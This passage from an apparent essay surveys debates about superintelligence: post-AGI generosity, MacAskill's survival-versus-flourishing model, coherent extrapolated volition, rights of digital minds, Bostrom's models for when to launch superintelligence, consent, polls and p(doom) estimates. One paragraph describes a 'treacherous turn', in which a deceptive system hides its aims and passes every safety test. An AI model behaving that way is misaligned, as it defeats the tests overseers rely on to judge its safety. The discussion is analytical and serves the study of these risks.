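That is more than twice the world's output in 2017, even after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. For it to be only 5% of output, the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks an economy run by machines with human-level intelligence might double every year or even every month.

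In such an economy, whether the rich gave anything would matter more than how much they gave. If 0.1% of a country's GDP could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving that much instead of nothing would make an enormous difference, and raising it to 10% might add little. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. They extend the idea to other causes that many people support a little and few oppose. A planner who cared only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor world because it makes meat cheaper, but would end it once the extra cost of meat became trivial.

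Epsilon-magnanimity works for goods that money can buy but not for power, because a bigger economy does not create more votes or more seats in a government. A regime could give everyone $40,000 a year and still make every important decision itself. Epsilon-magnanimity also leaves open the separate question of consent, which is whether the girl in Azerbaijan should have a say in the gamble as well as a share of the prize.

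### Is surviving enough?

If everyone lived comfortably and nobody took over the world, most people would probably call the result a success. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that such a future might still fall far short of what was possible. The essay opens a series from Forethought, a research organisation, and uses a simple model. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, write the expected value of the future as approximately

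S × F.

S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Such a loss includes extinction and any other outcome that permanently leaves the future worth almost nothing, such as a takeover by misaligned AI. F, for Flourishing, is how good the future would be if humanity avoided such a loss, as a share of the best feasible future.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best one. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. MacAskill uses the same figures and says they are close to his own views. He adds that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

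The ratio between the two gains is

[S ÷ (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) ÷ F],

so flourishing offers more room for improvement whenever S is larger than F. In the table, the first three rows use MacAskill's figures and the last two are invented to show how much depends on them.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
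| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The last row roughly represents what someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism might believe. Survival would then matter 19 times as much as flourishing, so MacAskill's argument depends on rejecting the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

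The fourth row represents the view that a rich, free and peaceful world would be nearly as good as any world could be. MacAskill thinks the difference between today's world and this ordinary utopia might be very small compared with the difference between that utopia and the best feasible future. Whether he is right depends largely on whether value keeps growing as a civilisation gets more resources. If people mostly want things they can have enough of, as in the $40,000 example, F could be high. If twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a civilisation that used a small fraction of the reachable galaxies would waste most of its potential. The model takes F as given, so a reader can accept its arithmetic but reject MacAskill's estimate of F and the priorities he bases on it.

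Under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if civilisation could never rise above 10% of the best feasible future, because it would have lost most of its potential. MacAskill would still count that civilisation as having survived. Part of his disagreement with people who work on existential risk is therefore about what counts as survival, though in practice many of them concentrate on extinction and takeover.

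MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that flourishing may be hard to influence. The figure of 36 compares the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. On his numbers, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the value of the future, and raising F by one point adds 0.008. Work on flourishing is therefore the better choice unless the same effort would raise the chance of survival by more than eight times as many points, which could easily be the case. A researcher who finds a way to detect deceptive AI has some idea of what it will be used for, while someone trying to improve the values of a civilisation centuries from now may have no effect or the wrong one. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority. The areas he finds promising include preventing a few people from seizing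 power, giving AI good and reflective values as well as making it correctable, and settling the rights of digital beings.

Flourishing may also be hard to define. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that people agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve. Almost everyone wants to prevent extinction, but a devout believer and a committed atheist may have very different pictures of the best possible world.

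In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues against aiming for any particular utopia. He points out that many utopias designed by past thinkers now look terrible, and he expects today's designs to look no better to later generations. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would bring too many at once and people would need some way to rank them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so that people have time to become wiser and better coordinated.

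He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be. He compares this to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but can still benefit from school. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, many futures still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

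This is a good answer to the charge that he is imposing a utopia. It does not remove the disagreement, because people who think they already know how everyone should live have little reason to keep other futures open. A viatopia also needs institutions that nobody can easily overturn, so its designers would have to decide early which rules to make hard to change.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

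A superintelligence might make or carry out many of these choices, so its designers would need to decide whose values it should follow. Following even one person's values is difficult. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI might aim to satisfy.

| What the AI follows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instructions | It takes them too literally, like the AI that circled endlessly in a racing game because this scored more than finishing |
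| Intentions | The person may be misinformed, or may intend to hurt someone |
| Preferences shown in behaviour | People who have always been poor may have learned to want little, and some people want to see others fail |
| Preferences the person would have if informed and rational | A well-informed person can still want something cruel |
| The person's interests | Stealing may be in one person's interest, and punishing an innocent person may be in a crowd's |
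| Moral values | People disagree about which values are right and who should choose them |

Yudkowsky's proposal resembles the fourth option but applies it to all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine would give him box B, acting on his "volition", the choice he would make if he knew the facts, rather than on his actual decision.

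Yudkowsky's AI would work out everyone's volition in the same way. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because the man he wants to become would be horrified by it.

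The AI would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it extrapolated people's wishes very far and found that their future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons their present selves could not understand. Yudkowsky says this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

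Two days after writing these rules, he decided that he had confused the question of how an AI should start finding out what people want with the question of what kind of world would be pleasant to live in. He concluded that the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the second question. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the idea obsolete almost at once, but his own text doesn't go that far. He kept the extrapolation as a starting point that could later be rewritten or replaced according to humanity's wishes, and warned that he might abandon it the following year.

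The extrapolation would start from the people alive when the AI was built, and they could later choose to include others, such as chimpanzees. The programmers would get no extra votes. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining that al-Qaeda terrorists are building the first superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid mistakes. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to consult all of humanity. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it. This is a good argument against programmers who want to write their own creed into the AI, but it doesn't show that the result would be good for everyone.

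People's wishes might never converge. Suppose a third of humanity ranks three futures in the order A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a majority would vote to replace any winner. Gabriel groups Yudkowsky's idea with other methods that combine individual views, and notes that every consistent rule for combining rankings breaks some very mild condition of reasonableness. Weighing how strongly people feel avoids the cycle, but someone then has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

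Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the AI would leave options open where people disagreed, and shut down safely if their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. This would protect people from an arbitrary choice, but an AI that did nothing would also leave them exposed to other dangers, including other people's AIs.

A harder problem is telling whether the extrapolation has worked. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no before the AI acted. But he says a good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies people today, just as interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800. The judge's horror would therefore not prove that the extrapolation had failed, which leaves the judge little basis for a decision. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should not override Fred once Fred has heard the argument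 and still disagrees. He allows an AI to go further because it could predict people much more reliably, but the judge could not easily check whether its predictions were reliable.

### Principles that people can accept now

Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the main task is political. He doubts that any single current moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if someone found one that did, evidence and reason alone would not persuade everyone, because sensible people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful AI would force it on people who rejected it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can regard as fair while still disagreeing about morality, and he considers three ways to find them, all drawn from political theory.

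One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights reduce suffering. But rights that only forbid harm give an AI little guidance about what to do, while rights to food or healthcare give more but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But companies wrote the largest share of these codes, Africa and South America were underrepresented, and people who endorsed fairness disagreed about what it required.

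The second is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they are. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want some human control, because they would value running their own lives. They might also refuse to call an AI aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people. In a later essay, Gabriel argues more firmly that AI systems that shape the basic institutions of society must produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

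The third is to let people discuss and vote on the principles. Voting can produce the same cycles as before, but it also gives the result a legitimacy that a hypothetical choice lacks, because people have endorsed it. Developers also collect opinions by asking people to rate an AI's answers, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that averaging these ratings may favour the majority and hide the differences between raters.

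Suppose most believers in some religion would give it up if they knew more. Yudkowsky's AI might treat their present faith as a mistake, like Fred's choice of box A when he doesn't know the diamond is in box B, whereas Gabriel's principles would have to be acceptable to the believers as they are. Gabriel's approach is safer if the AI's predictions might be wrong, and it treats people with more respect. But principles that nearly everyone can accept tend to be modest. They are well suited to setting limits on what a superintelligence may do, but they might lead to a future that MacAskill would value at a small fraction of the best one. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the moment, since past societies accepted serious injustices. The principles would therefore have to allow for revision.

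### The interests of digital minds

Asking what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance leaves open who counts as a person. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the vast majority of minds that ever exist will be digital. If some of these can suffer, someone behind the veil who did not know whether they would be human or digital would have a strong reason to protect both.

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, whatever their effect on the outside world, such as running a sentient program and mistreating it. Developers might do this unintentionally, because training can create large numbers of half-working agents, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent can become before it has feelings that matter morally. Unlike an animal, a digital mind might have no voice or face to show that it is in pain, and thousands of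 copies might run in parallel inside a data centre.

It is also unclear what such a mind would want. Treatment that would hurt an animal might not bother a program that interprets the same signal differently. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers might even build an AI that is as intelligent as a person but has no interest in being free. Some readers will think this would solve the problem, while others will think that creating a contented servant is itself wrong.

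Political rights are harder still. If a digital mind equivalent to a human had the vote, and it and its copies each made a new copy every day, they would outnumber the human population after 33 days. Bostrom and colleagues say a democracy would have three uncomfortable options. It could deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let those who could afford the most copies win elections. One version of the first option would make a voter share a single vote with any copies. This would remove the electoral incentive to make copies, but the thousandth copy would have almost no say, even though it might have as much at stake as the original.

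Supporting a new population raises similar problems. A state can promise to feed every child because parents have only a few. If minds could copy themselves without limit, the same promise would bankrupt the state. One proposal in the paper is that anyone who creates a mind should first set aside enough money to give it a decent life.

Today's machines may feel nothing, and people could give up real power and wealth for things that only appear to have interests. This is a strong reason not to give machines the vote early, because it would be hard to take back, but a weaker reason to ignore their possible suffering, since avoiding some kinds of mistreatment might take few resources in a rich world. Yudkowsky's proposal would base the decision about whom to include on the extrapolated wishes of people alive now, and a democratic process would leave it to present voters. The beings with the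 most at stake would therefore depend on others to include them under either approach.

### Would people still have a purpose?

Humans could be safe, rich and fairly treated and still find that nothing they did was needed. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where technology is as advanced as it can be and people have solved their political problems. In the shallower of the two kinds of redundancy he describes, machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with leisure. In the deeper kind, much of that leisure loses its point as well. People wouldn't need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could give them the knowledge directly, and a robot might bring up their children better than they could.

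Bostrom does not think this would make life worthless. People could still feel great pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty or understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that require effort. Golf, for example, requires getting the ball into the hole with clubs rather than by hand, and a golfer who wants to play a round herself cannot have a machine play it for her. Other people might also give them purposes they don't have to invent. If a friend wants you to remember a birthday or keep up a family tradition, having a machine do it for you would not fulfill the friend's wish.

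People who value pleasure above all will find little to worry about here, but those who think a good life has to make a difference to the world may find the golfer's goal a poor substitute for curing a disease, even if the golfer enjoys it more. Still, it would be strange to keep diseases in existence so that people could have the satisfaction of curing them.

Politics may be one of the last activities in which people are needed. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest in their 2020 paper that a superintelligence might eventually predict what people want without asking them, and that voting might come to seem "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. They leave open whether taking part would still be valuable for its own sake. If it would, some human control is part of a good outcome, and a superintelligence that made perfect decisions without consulting anyone would not fully achieve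 one.

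## How much risk of extinction could the benefits justify, and who may decide?

People might reasonably accept some risk of extinction if superintelligence could save enough lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk would be worth taking if only the interests of people already alive count. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which other writers had compared it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so deciding never to build one would also lead to deaths.

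Bostrom's models include counterparts to three factors that matter when a patient with severe heart disease decides whether and when to have an operation: how quickly the disease is likely to kill, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, and how good life would be afterwards. Without the operation, the patient has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up. The operation is far more dangerous on the day but offers many healthy years if it succeeds.

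### The simplest model

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have an average of 40 years left to live. This is close to the difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and stays there. At that rate, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

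Let *x* be the probability that launching a superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching is better for people alive today if

*x* < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

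Here m<sub>0</sub> is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1/40), and m<sub>1</sub> is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The value of a year of life is q<sub>0</sub> before the launch and q<sub>1</sub> after it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Life expectancy after success | Life is as good as now | Life is twice as good | Life is ten times as good |
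|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and made them no better, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. But he told readers online that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at high risk.

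The 97% figure also values a year of life in the distant future as much as one that starts now. Many people care less about benefits the longer they have to wait for them. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 under Bostrom's formulas, and the 1,400 years about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44% (1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6), which is still a very large gamble.

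### How long would it be worth waiting?

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. They could wait while researchers make the system safer, although some of those alive today would die before it was ready. Bostrom models this by assuming that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

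(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *r* measures how fast the risk is falling. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the rule is to launch at a risk of 19%. Beyond that point, another year of research would save fewer existing people than would die of ordinary causes while they waited.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
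|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the system soon becomes safe, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In the top row, people would launch a system with an 80% chance of killing everyone because, under the assumptions, they would otherwise die of old age before it became much safer.

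Other assumptions change the best delay. The next table starts from a 50% risk, and each row adds one assumption to those above it.

| What the model includes | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| A discount rate of 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
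| Extra years worth less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because it shrinks the value of living for centuries. The prospect of a better life after the launch makes them less cautious, and if that life were much better, discounting would make them want to launch sooner. The last row accounts for most people's unwillingness to take a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. This caution lengthens the waits, but not dramatically. If the risk fell by 10% a year, people would still launch when it was about 21%.

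These models describe average people. Someone aged 80 or gravely ill has much less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch. It would favour a later launch if years beyond about 70 added little to a life, because the young would then have the most to lose. He rejects the view that those years add little, citing a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

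### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once the system exists, then slow down as researchers run out of easier problems. Until then, they can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their own work.

In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year during that time. Once they have built it, the rate jumps to 70% a year for three or four months, drops to 25% for the next year, and then returns to 5%. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 39% when the system is ready, 27% after the months of fastest progress, and 20% a year later. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two periods of faster progress. Waiting another five years would reduce the risk only to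 about 16%.

If the developers could skip the first five years, the model's best plan would be to do so, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

The case for moving quickly depends heavily on the rapid safety progress expected once researchers can study the finished system. They might learn a great deal from it, but not if it hides its aims until it is powerful enough to act on them, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn." His model of safety tests leaves out such deception. It assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, whereas a deceptive system might pass every one.

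A late pause also requires good timing. Clark, in *Import AI 445* (2026), says critics might compare Bostrom's advice to telling someone to catch a falling knife. Developers who stop too early gain little, and those who stop too late may be unable to prevent a disaster. Bostrom recognises that pausing too early might make people less willing to pause again when it mattered, and that exempting the armed forces might move the most dangerous work into secret programmes. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

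### What if future generations count?

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, on which a choice matters only for its effects on people who already exist. On an impersonal view, all the value a choice leads to matters, including the lives of people not yet born. Extinction is far worse on this view because it also prevents every later generation from living.

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that every year of delay in settling the universe wastes enormous resources, but that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. He judged that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the galaxies people could reach will remain usable for a billion years, for example, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time. He also noted that people who cared only about those already alive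 would have more reason to hurry, since they would want the technology to arrive in time to save them.

Waiting is risky even on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this risk with the risk from deploying AGI. On this approach, people should keep waiting as long as another year of research improves humanity's chance of survival by more than the year's other dangers reduce it.

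The two views differ most clearly in the earlier case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year (an invented figure). Under the impersonal rule, the launch should then wait about 38 years, until the risk from launching is below 1%.

| | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait about 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe at launch | 50% | 19% | 0.9% |
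| Chance that a person alive today dies before the launch | 0% | 21% | 61% |
| Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 50% | 81% | 95% |

Neither view favours launching immediately in this case. But waiting 38 years instead of 9.4 would raise humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points and deprive about a quarter of the people now alive of their chance of a much longer life. Someone who cares about both has to decide how to weigh the two, which more modelling cannot settle.

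The impersonal view allows some gambles. If other dangers had a 0.3% chance of destroying humanity each year, people who hold this view would launch superintelligence at an extinction risk of nearly 3%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also points out that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, because these people could respond by launching sooner.

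Philosophers disagree about whether and why extinction would be bad. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes three main positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for example because it kills billions of people. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of the loss of what would have come afterwards, such as future lives or achievements. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Bostrom's 2026 models fit the equivalence position most closely, since they count the deaths of existing people but nothing that would have come later.

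### Objections to the calculation

Häggström regards Bostrom as one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He first objects that the analysis considers only people alive today, which he finds very uncharacteristic of someone whose earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later.

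Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts of a complicated moral question separately is useful. When a critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support speeding up AI, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

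It is reasonable to study one moral view at a time, and *Astronomical Waste* did the same with a view that counts future generations. But Bostrom presents the comparison with surgery as the right one without repeating that it depends on leaving future generations out. The results are also quite sensitive to that choice. One reader asked what would happen if people had a modest concern for the future and would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example above, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%.

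Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. If ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks they would find the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers risking everyone's lives on those grounds unacceptably paternalistic.

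Bostrom expects people's concern for their relatives roughly to cancel out, since an old person might want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might want an earlier one to save a grandparent. This does not cover people who care about humanity after their own families are gone. Bostrom accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need separate treatment, in the analysis he has put off.

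It is unclear how strong that wish is. One participant in the online discussion argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. The respondents thought that people should prevent it, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and allowed humanity to recover. More of them found it uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that many people care about the distant future but do not usually think about it, so their real preferences are hard to determine.

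The 97% figure drew a different objection. Bostrom notes that the *x* in his formula can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the simple model therefore treats two deals as equally good. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no one to have descendants.

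Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. He said the simple model ignores many important considerations, some of which his later models include. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths were the same, and that some people care about how unequal the results are as well as whether everyone had the same chance.

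These replies are fair, but they also limit what the calculation can show. If it matters morally how people die and how unequal the results are, a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. The formula also assumes that everyone would get the extra years, but a company or government that controlled the treatment could keep it for a few. A dictator might even give people very long lives that they would rather not live, and the formula does not account for outcomes worse than death.

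The comparison with surgery also assumes that no other treatment is available. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence would justify much longer waits. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe system, because most people now alive could still expect to benefit. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

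### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when an operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and sees this as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström had already argued for consent in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), a paper on whether anyone may take such risks on behalf of others. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to banning superintelligence, which he says even he might find excessive. But he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

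In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision. An analysis of the risks can inform that decision without settling who should make it. He added that the process that decides AI's future will probably not be the most legitimate one possible, so people may mainly want to know in which direction to try to influence it.

This answers the charge that Bostrom's argument requires a small elite to decide for everyone, but it does not give developers permission to go ahead. If the benefits are as good as he thinks, people have a reason to say yes, but someone still has to ask them. Compensating people for the risk, as he and his co-authors proposed in 2020, would not remove this requirement, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if she offers to pay him afterwards.

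Waiting also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, which is a difficulty for Häggström. If a majority votes for a delay of 20 years, some people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. A dying person could fairly ask why everyone else's consent counts and hers does not. The usual answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. People can also end a delay if they change their minds, whereas they could not reverse extinction. This second point is a strong reason for humanity as a whole to wait, but it does not help the person who dies during the delay.

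Majority consent is also weaker than the consent doctors need. If 60% of the world's people voted to launch, more than three billion others, including children, would face a risk they had rejected or had no say in. Democracies impose risks on minorities when they permit cars and nuclear power stations, but those risks are far smaller and do not threaten everyone at once. A majority vote is therefore best seen as a minimum condition. Requiring one would stop a company or government from gambling with everyone's lives against most people's wishes, but it would not make the gamble fair to each person who had to take part.

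It would also be hard to ensure that consent is informed. A patient can ask how many people have survived the same operation, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, and experts' estimates of the danger differ enormously. The companies asking for consent would also know more than the public and would profit if the public agreed. They might use something like Bostrom's super-persuader to campaign for that agreement. For a vote to be meaningful, voters would need independent information about the risks and a real possibility of refusing.

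### What the public wants

No one has held such a vote, but polls give some idea of what people think. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that they should never build it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which may have influenced how it framed the choices.

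A Gallup survey from the spring of 2025 supports the same conclusion. It asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question was about AI in general, and someone who wants rules for chatbots may have no settled view about superintelligence.

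Both surveys covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, so they don't show what most people in the world want. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 70% said that AI needs regulation. That survey is much broader, but people can support regulation and still want superintelligence soon.

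These results count against any claim that the public has already agreed to a race. They also suggest that supporters of superintelligence would have to persuade many people to meet Häggström's condition, or that of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support. But the 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who would never accept it, and it does not show how much safety would be enough. A person who demands proof might still accept a 1% risk if she had a fatal illness, and might refuse it if she had young children. None of these polls included a question about what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a much longer and healthier life, which is the choice Bostrom describes.

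## Why do experts disagree about whether superintelligence is an existential risk?

Experts give widely different values for p(doom), their term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Less famous researchers disagree too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that about 40% of machine-learning researchers in a large survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The magazine New Humanist gives 5% as the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts.

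Experts' estimates of p(doom) differ partly because they are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). "Doom" can also mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives 10% to 25%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that his figure includes people misusing AI and AI provoking conflict between people. It traces Hinton's 50% to an interview in which he said he was "kind of 50-50" on whether humanity would find a good way forward. Elsewhere he has given a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. Different definitions cannot explain the whole gap between estimates, which range from 0% to almost 100%.

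### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think the debate starts from the wrong picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, but in the paper's outline they call the usual conception of superintelligence "incoherent".

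Their main argument is that new technology takes a long time to change society. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk with the same title as the essay, gives an example of each stage:

- researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model;
- companies build a product on it, such as an AI code editor;
- early users find uses for it, such as making simple apps of their own;
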